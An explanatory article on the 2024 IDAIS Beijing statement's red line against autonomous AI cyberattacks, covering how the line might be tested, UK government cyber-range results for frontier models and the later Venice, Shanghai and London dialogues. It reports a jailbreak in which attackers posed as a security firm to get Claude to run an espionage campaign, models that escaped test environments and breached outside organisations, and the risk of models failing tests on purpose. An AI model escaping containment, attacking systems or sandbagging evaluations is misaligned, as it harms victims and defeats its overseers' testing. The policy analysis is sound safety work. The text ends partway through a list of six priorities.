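# The 2024 Beijing scientists' statement and its red line on AI cyberattacks

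## The Beijing meeting of March 2024 and the five red lines

In March 2024, 24 scientists, governance experts and company executives from China and the West signed a statement in Beijing naming five things that no artificial intelligence (AI) system should do or be able to do. The fourth was to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories called the five limits red lines, a term in AI policy for limits that an AI system, its developer or its user must never cross. The English text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a few hundred words long, and most of it deals with how governments and developers might enforce the limits.

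The statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese, Western and other scientists and governance experts. The series began in October 2023, and its fifth meeting was in London in 2026. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) groups the IDAIS texts with joint statements from international summits and from "track II" dialogues, which are talks among people who do not negotiate for their governments.

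The Beijing text does not refer to critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, hospitals, finance and air traffic control. The group first raised that concern in London, where, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories made protecting such systems a priority.

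### From Ditchley Park to Beijing

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, organised the event with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) gives the dialogue's purpose as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments and preparing further cooperation against worst-case outcomes, including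 human extinction.

Tsinghua AIR reported that more than 20 experts met at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire, from 18 to 20 October 2023, and that some of them signed a joint statement. CHAI published the statement, with 19 names, on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024), by Nathan Gardels, mistakenly places this first dialogue at Bletchley.

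The Ditchley signatories focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They thought such systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and saw a serious risk that later ones would escape human control. They wanted governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres, track incidents and have developers independently audited.

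They also asked for "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy, and for governments to cooperate to keep the means of shutting systems down. Before deploying a system, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross these lines. For the most advanced models, they would have to do so during training as well. The text in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) does not specify any of the lines or mention cyberattacks, which left the second dialogue to define them.

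### Two days in March

The Safe AI Forum, a FAR.AI project that runs the dialogues, and the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a Chinese research institute, hosted the second meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The stated subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. On the first day the participants presented AI safety research agendas, discussed possible regulatory systems and agreed on the statement. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024), Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part, found "remarkable agreement" on safety and on the lines humanity must never cross.

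On the second day the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Financial Times described the officials' presence as "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes", in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* (2024).

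It seems safe to infer that the Chinese government tolerated the forum, since it would have been hard to hold such a meeting in Beijing, with serving officials in the room, against its wishes. It is less clear that the government endorsed the outcomes. The organisers' account does not identify the officials or their ministries, and the description of enthusiasm is the organisers' own. On 24 March, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui gave a speech on AI governance at the China Development Forum, a high-level venue where Chinese officials meet foreign experts and business leaders. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, found no new official position in the speech.

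### Who signed

Three signatories were Turing laureates: Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Other academic computer scientists who signed included Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Dawn Song of Berkeley. The governance scholars included Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Gillian Hadfield, then at Toronto, and Robert Trager of Oxford. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and three leading figures from BAAI also signed.

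The company signatories were almost all Chinese. They included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; and the heads of the smaller firm RealAI and the software group AsiaInfo. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic appears on the list of Beijing signatories that IDAIS publishes. The agreement between China and the West was therefore lopsided, because Chinese developers and scientists were joined mostly by Western academics with no frontier company behind them.

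Concordia AI counts 24 signatories, while the IDAIS website lists 25 people under its Beijing label, including both co-founders of the Safe AI Forum. Thirteen of those 25 have Chinese affiliations, eleven have Western ones, and one works in Singapore. Concordia AI also mentions "UK government officials" among the signatories, but the organisers' list has none.

The statement did not bind any company or state. Concordia AI considered the signatures of Zhang Peng and Li Hang notable because neither had previously voiced major concern about frontier AI risks, but it also pointed out that Zhipu and ByteDance had not committed to any concrete safety measures.

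Hinton's signature on the statement is not in dispute, but his part in the meeting is uncertain. The organisers list him among the attendees. Yet Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a report on the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, says that trip "appears to be" his first visit to China, and Liang and Chen (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton's first China visit*, say without qualification that it was. The most likely explanation is that he joined the Beijing meeting by video, though no account confirms this. Remote participants can be counted as attendees, as Bengio was the following year when Gu (2025), in *"AI Godfather" Hinton, Andrew Yao and Other Scientists*, published on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, listed him among those attending the Shanghai dialogue and noted in brackets that he was remote.

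### The five lines

The signatories offered their list as incomplete and promised to extend it at later dialogues. In their order, the lines are:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should be capable of copying or upgrading itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well as making an exact copy.
2. Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
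3. Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception. No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross one of the other four lines.

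The deception line is narrower than its title suggests, and a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund does not cross it. The signatories wanted to protect the testing that everything else depended on, because a regulator who tests whether a model can replicate itself or break into a bank learns nothing if the model can reliably hide that ability.

Much of the list depends on the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently", which the signatories left undefined. They knew the lines were not yet usable as tests, and called for methods to "operationalize" them, or make them measurable, before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them. To do this, they recommended investing in red teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and in automated evaluation under human oversight, so that the tests could keep pace with the models.

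### The enforcement plan

The signatories called on national governments to immediately introduce registration for AI models and training runs (the long computations that produce the models) above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would let each government see the most advanced AI within its borders and give it "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The signatories gave no figures for the thresholds.

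The Beijing statement adds an international layer above this, which the Ditchley text lacked. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements. An international audit would check whether each country's rules met the common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Because the audit would cover a country's rules rather than individual models, a developer with a harmless product could lose its foreign customers if its government was lax. This would give the developer a reason to want strict rules at home.

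The signatories expected that making access to foreign markets depend on an audit would prevent anyone from developing or deploying a system that breached the lines. That looks optimistic, because exclusion from foreign markets hurts developers less when their home market is large, and most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, which have very large ones. The signatories also did not say who would conduct the audit. They called more generally for multilateral institutions and agreements to govern AGI, with enforcement mechanisms, but did not specify their form.

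The statement would require a developer to "convincingly demonstrate" that its model would not cross the red lines, so a regulator would not have to prove the model dangerous. The signatories gave "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as examples of how to do this. These methods differ greatly in strength. An evaluation shows what testers managed to get a model to do in the time they had. A proof would cover every case, but in 2024 nobody knew how to prove this about a large language model. For the systems of that time, the requirement therefore meant testing in practice.

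The signatories asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, the same figure as in the Ditchley statement. Some of them may have considered this figure open to negotiation. Zhang HongJiang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed both statements, but Concordia AI noted that he supported a minimum of 10 or 15 per cent at a roundtable published later in March. The Beijing text also proposes visiting-researcher programmes and specialist conferences to build up the field.

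The Ditchley statement of October 2023 called for a system and all its copies to be shut down immediately if it crossed a red line. The Beijing statement omits this demand and deals almost wholly with prevention. It gives governments, in general terms, the power to restrict dangerous models, but it prescribes no response if a system is found to have crossed a line.

### The Cold War comparison

The signatories cited a precedent from the depths of the Cold War, when coordination among scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". They wrote that humanity needed to coordinate again to avert a catastrophe from a new technology. They considered the stakes comparable, writing that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

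The signatories did not cite a particular treaty or forum. Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute co-hosted the third dialogue in Venice later in 2024, compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appealed to scientists of East and West to meet and warn of the nuclear danger. About thirty met in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the meetings continued. Gardels credits them with influence on the conventions against biological and chemical weapons and on three nuclear arms treaties: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. The Beijing plan partly resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states forgo nuclear weapons and keep access to civilian nuclear technology. The signatories wanted to stop the most dangerous AI from spreading "while ensuring broad access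 to the benefits".

Sceptics quickly attacked the analogy. Under the Slashdot excerpt, one reader attributed nuclear restraint to the first nuclear powers' wish to keep their monopoly and to fear of retaliation, an explanation that gives scientists' appeals little credit. Another argued that Cold War treaties worked because each side could detect the other's tests, whereas no comparable signal shows what someone is doing with a trained model. The point about detection is more damaging to the Beijing plan. A government has some chance of spotting a large training run, because it takes conspicuous quantities of chips and electricity. But the finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and the signatories offered no way for one state to check what another had trained or where the copies had gone.

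## What the cyberattack line forbids, and whether it has been crossed

Whether any AI system has crossed the cyberattack line depends on words the signatories left undefined. The most natural reading is that the line bans the ability to carry out such attacks, even if a system never uses it. On that reading, models very probably crossed the line in 2026, when British government testers saw two of them take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help. If the line bans only actual attacks, the best-documented ones did not cross it, because people still directed them and the reported harm was mostly espionage, downtime and footholds in networks.

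### The wording

The words "able to" make the cyberattack line a ban on capability. A system that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack breaches it even if its owner only uses the system to answer customer emails. Under the power-seeking line, in IDAIS's English text, no system should "take actions" to increase its power unduly, so a system that could do this but never tries does not breach that line. The stricter wording of the cyberattack line fits the Beijing enforcement plan, which relied on developers demonstrating safety in advance. But it could also rule out systems used for defence, because finding a hole in a network to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in.

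It is unclear whether a system counts as "able" to attack when it has safeguards meant to stop it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to block them. One could argue that a model that reliably refuses is unable to attack, and the signatories' word "system" partly supports this, since a system includes the filters around a model. The argument fails for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. It is also weak for a closed model if attackers can use prompts to get around the refusals.

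The word "autonomously" limits the cyberattack line to attacks that a system carries out by itself. Helping human attackers falls outside it, even if a model taught thousands of people to hack. The weapons line is broader in this respect because it also covers advice to a person who does the work. Few AI-assisted attacks are fully automatic, and the statement does not specify how autonomous an attack must be to count.

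The signatories set no monetary threshold for "serious financial losses or equivalent harm." They also did not say whether to judge a loss relative to the victim's size, whether to add up many small thefts, or how to put a monetary value on stolen secrets or leaked medical records.

The signatories also named no target and exempted nobody. An intelligence agency's hacking system would breach the line if it could cause enough damage, and so would a tool that a bank's staff use to test its defences. The replication line makes an exception for copying with "explicit human approval and assistance", but the cyberattack line has no equivalent. The signatories may not have thought about testers. A regulator would have to consider them, and would find any exemption hard to enforce because an attacker can use the same tool.

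### An invented theft

Suppose an AI agent, a model that can use software tools and act over many steps, takes part in a theft that costs a firm $5 million. The agent does 180 of the 200 steps, or 90 per cent. A person does the other 20, which include picking the firm and approving the key moves.

| What "autonomously" requires | If $1 million is a serious loss | If only $100 million is |
|---|---|---|
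| The agent does most of the steps | Crossed | Not crossed |
| The agent does every step | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| The agent makes the key decisions | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| The agent could have done it all alone | Crossed if a rerun without the person succeeds | Crossed only if the agent could also rob about 20 such firms |

The bottom row is the capability reading, which fits the words "able to" best. On this reading, the agent already had the forbidden ability if the person's approvals were a formality, but not if the person supplied judgement that the agent lacked. Investigators could not tell which was true from a record of the theft alone. They would have to run the agent again in a simulation, with nobody helping.

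A fixed sum also doesn't account for the size of the victim. Five million dollars is 12.5 per cent of a year's revenue for a firm that takes in $40 million, and 0.05 per cent for one that takes in $10 billion. With a threshold of 1 per cent of annual revenue, stealing $5 million would count only if the victim were the smaller firm.

Now suppose the firm's bank blocks the transfer at the last moment. Under a conduct ban, the agent has not crossed the line, because nobody loses anything. Under a capability ban, the verdict is the same as if the transfer had gone through, because the agent is just as capable. That verdict also would not change if the firm had hired the person to test its defences and got its money back the next morning.

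### Turning the line into a test

To test whether an AI system crosses the line, a regulator would have to decide how much human help to allow, how often an attack must succeed and how much loss counts. Autonomy is the easiest of the three to test, because testers can give an agent a goal and leave it alone. They usually do this in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks.

Reliability is harder to judge, because an agent that usually fails can still succeed if an attacker runs it repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The true chance is probably lower in a real network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. Simulated attacks cause no financial loss, so a regulator would have to estimate the loss from what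 breaches of similar networks have cost. The main public tests measure how far an attack gets but do not include such an estimate.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI made an early attempt at such measurement in their 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The Beijing statement has only red lines, and the framework adds yellow lines as early warnings. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, while a yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already set out the idea of a yellow line as an early warning. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone, where developers may deploy them routinely and keep monitoring them. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers should suspend the development or deployment of any model in the red zone.

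For cyber offence, the framework's users consider together the setting in which a model operates, who might misuse it and what it can do. The possible attackers range from criminals who want to run cheap attacks at scale to states running long campaigns against several strategic targets. The framework covers "uplift", meaning help to a human attacker, as well as autonomy, so it includes cases that the Beijing line leaves out.

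The laboratory's companion study tested 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers, with a cut-off of 10 July 2025. To measure uplift, it used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions in which the solver must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Each model tried each puzzle once, with up to three answers and 30 messages. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did best, solving 25 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini and two versions of Anthropic's Claude solved 22.5 per cent, and the smallest models solved none.

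Security knowledge predicted these scores poorly. Meta's smallest Llama model answered 83 per cent of the questions in one security quiz correctly but solved none of the puzzles. Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved 5 per cent of the puzzles with its reasoning mode off and 17.5 per cent with it on.

A separate experiment tested autonomy more directly, in 15 scenarios. Nine involved a single known flaw, three involved picking out the vulnerable machines among several, one required a chain of linked break-ins, and two put a firewall in the way. A model had up to five attempts at each scenario, of at most 150 steps each. The laboratory defined an autonomous attack as one that runs from analysing a flaw to producing a working exploit, so an attack could count without causing any financial loss.

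Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. The tests probably slightly underestimated what AI could do at the time. They allowed only thirty messages, which is a tight limit for a hard puzzle, and they covered o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet but not the larger o3 and Claude Opus 4, which OpenAI and Anthropic also sold. For the next edition, dated February 2026, the researchers expanded the autonomy test to 32 environments and added exercises in which AI attackers and AI defenders take turns, so that the defenders learn to harden a system.

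The 2025 finding soon went out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* records that by 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become the first model to complete every CyBench task.

### What the models can do

The best public evidence on capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was a step up from its predecessors. One test, called The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

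AISI concluded that the model could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. The range had no active defenders or security monitoring. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* also stresses this limitation. But the Beijing line does not require a well-defended victim. Small firms with poor security can suffer losses that are serious for them, so there was already a fair case in April that a model had the forbidden ability.

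OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the gains were therefore not limited to one model family. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

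AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as the length of security task, in human expert time, that a model can complete alone at a given reliability. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that it was unclear whether their results were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

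The newest result, from 1 December 2026, is much stronger. AISI spent five months building a range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find, and its builders followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", a threshold in the company's scale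 of cyber capability.

These runs satisfy the autonomy element, because AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models worked "without human help". They also satisfy the capability element, with reservations. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. For these reasons, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against concluding that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

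The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these gaps, since alert defenders could notice an intruder within 15 hours. But many companies have nobody watching overnight. Nobody lost money in the simulation, though an intruder who controls a company's whole network can usually steal from it or stop it working. The NCSC took the result seriously enough to write, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

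The safeguards matter less as the ability spreads to open-weight models. In August 2026 AISI found that these models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a test run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If the seven-month gap holds, a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards will match Zero Energy's winners during 2027.

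AISI's *Incident Report* also disclosed that in July 2026 agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. No attacker was directing the agents, so this meets the red line's autonomy requirement more clearly than any criminal case does, but it is not evidence of serious loss.

### What attackers have done

A real case closely resembles the invented theft. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of an operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by persuading it that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. According to the summary in Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation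 by itself, against about 30 targets including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim (2025) adds in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers breached only a small number of these targets.

The campaign meets the autonomy element only if it is enough for Claude to have done most of the work, and the estimate of Claude's share comes from Anthropic alone. The campaign shows real capability, but not that Claude could have carried it out without its operators. It is doubtful that the campaign meets the loss element. Its aim was espionage, so it would count only if stolen information is "equivalent harm", and the signatories gave no way to decide that.

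A year later, such attacks had become much more common. On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software designed for authorised security testing. One such tool, ARTEX, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission. The damage in the British cases seems to have been moderate. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) mentions some downtime and some footholds that attackers could use later. On that evidence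 the attacks were partly autonomous, and the loss element remains unproven.

In reply to the more alarmed accounts, the NCSC said that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, with tools that gave them no capability they could not already get, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. It said the attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost. Familiar precautions therefore still work. In the Beijing statement, the weapons line applies only if a model would "substantially increase" what people can already do. The cyberattack line makes no such comparison, so an autonomous theft would breach it even if the method were old.

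The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December 2026. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and says that campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the term a Trump administration order prescribes for AI. It does not refer to a more advanced kind of system.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that earlier that week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

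According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, and the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. The campaigns therefore fall short of full autonomy, and there is too little information to judge the losses. The summary also shows how hard it would be to withdraw such a tool once it is public. The code-hosting site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, about three months after its release. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of the 8,427 belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

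## What the Venice, Shanghai and London meetings did with the line

The group met three more times after Beijing. In Venice in September 2024, the participants designed a procedure for enforcing the red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, they turned to AI systems that deceive people and said little about cyberattacks. In London in April 2026, they made AI-enabled cyberattacks their first subject. By then they treated the capability that the Beijing line forbids as already existing, and they asked governments and developers to control who could use it.

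### Venice: a procedure for enforcement

The third dialogue ran from 6 to 8 September 2024. It focused on enforcement mechanisms for the Beijing red lines, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the scientists on the second day, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

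IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers to the red lines without listing them. It says developers should show national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". It does not repeat the five lines or use the word "cyberattack". The phrase "such as" makes the Beijing list an example that governments could change.

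Their main addition was the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to deploy. The signatories required this to be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community.

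They proposed no figures. Suppose, though, that a government sets its threshold for cyberattacks at one takeover of a simulated company network in ten attempts. A model with growing cyber ability would then go through these steps:

1. The developer registers the model and tests it regularly. An early version fails all ten attempts, so it needs only limited testing.
2. A later version succeeds three times. The government can now forbid further training or release until independent experts approve a safety case.
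3. Outside auditors check the developer's claims, with enough access to its staff, systems and records to do so.
4. After release, automated checks keep assessing the model's behaviour, and shut it down if someone uses it in a setting that the safety case did not cover.
5. If a severe incident happens anyway, national authorities follow a contingency plan that they have already agreed with other countries.

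The contingency plan fills a gap in the Beijing statement, which prescribes no response to a breach.

The safety case would probably be the hardest part. Suppose criminals try to misuse the model 10,000 times a month and its filters stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts. Ten get through, and if the model succeeds in three attacks out of ten, intruders take over three company networks a month. To bring that below one a year, the filters would have to stop more than 99.997 per cent of attempts. Auditors would therefore have to examine the estimate of criminal demand and the failure rate of the filters as closely as the model's test scores. Users can remove the filters from an open-weight model, so the same assumptions would give 3,000 takeovers a month.

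This calculation treats the filters as part of the system. The Venice wording supports that, because the signatories asked developers to show that their "system design" was safe. On this reading, a developer could release a model that would be capable of a ruinous attack if nothing restrained it. The Beijing wording doesn't make clear whether that is acceptable.

The threshold also has to leave enough time to act. In February 2026, AISI estimated that models' time horizon for security tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if the red line were at tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and a developer needed six months to prepare and defend a safety case, the threshold would have to be at about 8 hours. Two models soon exceeded AISI's trend, so a cautious regulator would set the threshold even lower.

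To coordinate all this, the signatories proposed an international body of national AI safety authorities. It would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", a term they left undefined. They kept the Beijing idea that access to markets should depend on meeting global standards. The most similar existing body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Australian government describes the network's members as meeting in Vancouver to advance AI safety science, which is a much narrower task than holding states to common rules.

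The Beijing plan gave states no way to check what other states had trained. The Venice signatories called for research into checks that use outside audits, software that keeps audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They hoped states could eventually verify one another's declarations of large training runs. To pay for the research, they proposed global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development, a vaguer target than the one third of budgets the Beijing signatories had wanted for safety.

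### Shanghai: deception and rules about behaviour

By the fourth dialogue, from 22 to 25 July 2025, the group's main worry was that AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. Concordia AI lists three calls in the resulting statement, the "Shanghai Consensus": safety assurance from frontier developers, commitments to global and verifiable "behavioral red lines", and research on AI that is safe by design. The signatories kept the general idea of red lines, but neither Concordia AI's summary nor the organisers' own mentions cyberattacks.

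Concordia AI also noted that earlier IDAIS statements had placed the dangers mostly in the future, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems showed both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Propensity means what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

Deception matters to the cyberattack line because a ban on a capability depends on testing. A model that can take over a network in 30 per cent of attempts will very probably succeed at least once in ten tries. But if it recognises the test and fails on purpose, testers will see only failures, however many attempts they run, and cannot tell whether the model was unable to attack or did not try.

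A conduct ban, which forbids an action whether or not anyone could have predicted it, avoids part of this problem. To verify a capability ban, a regulator has to establish that nobody could get the model to carry out the attack with any prompt or software tool. Even a sound result can go out of date, because users find better ways to draw ability out of the same model. A breach of a conduct ban, by contrast, leaves logs and often a victim, and one well-documented case is enough to establish it. The difference is larger between rival states, because a thorough capability test requires access to a model that its owner may want to keep secret, while a victim can sometimes detect an attack without that access.

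A conduct ban still depends on someone checking the logs for violations. In July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. DW reports that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own models, and that Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken out of testing and breached an outside organisation's systems. Those breaches would violate a conduct ban, but they might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

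For cyberattacks, a more serious drawback of a conduct ban is that a regulator can establish a breach only after the attack. Attackers also hide their tracks, so a bank may know that someone robbed it but be unable to show that an AI system was responsible. And a deceptive model could behave well whenever it detected monitoring. A conduct ban is easier to verify but offers weaker protection, so it would work better as a supplement to capability testing than as a replacement.

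The Shanghai meeting called for verifiable red lines but left others to work out how to verify them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks on how to establish "measurable and enforceable red line thresholds", so this work was still at an early stage. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists from China, the US and elsewhere to determine how independent checks can work without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Dong expects the issue to remain political because people would still disagree about where to draw the red lines.

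### London: cyberattacks come first

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The full statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI was strengthening malicious non-state actors by "lowering the floor for who can cause harm" and by increasing how much harm they could do. They thought the danger was most acute in cyberattacks and that biological misuse was following more slowly.

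They forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They defined non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. Their examples of attacks that had once required a well-resourced attacker were ones that disabled hospitals, water supplies, power grids, air traffic control or financial markets. This list added critical infrastructure to the group's account of cyberattacks. In Venice, the signatories had mentioned "critical systems" only to ask for reports on where organisations were building AI into them.

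The British government was also growing more concerned. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter dated two days before the meeting, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that new models were becoming capable of work that "previously required rare expertise".

The signatories set six priorities for cyberattacks, which they called necessary but not sufficient:

1. Critical infrastructure. Governments should urgently strengthen critical systems, drawing on national cybersecurity agencies, operators and defensive specialists.
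2. Evaluation. The leading AI jurisdictions should each develop the capacity to test frontier systems for attack capabilities.
3. Testing and delay. Governments and developers should jointly set capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay. A "legal compact" should fix these rules, because voluntary commitments alone are not enough.
4. Access controls. Developers should give "validated defenders" early access so that they can repair flaws before wider release. For the most capable models, developers should also check users' identities and monitor for misuse.
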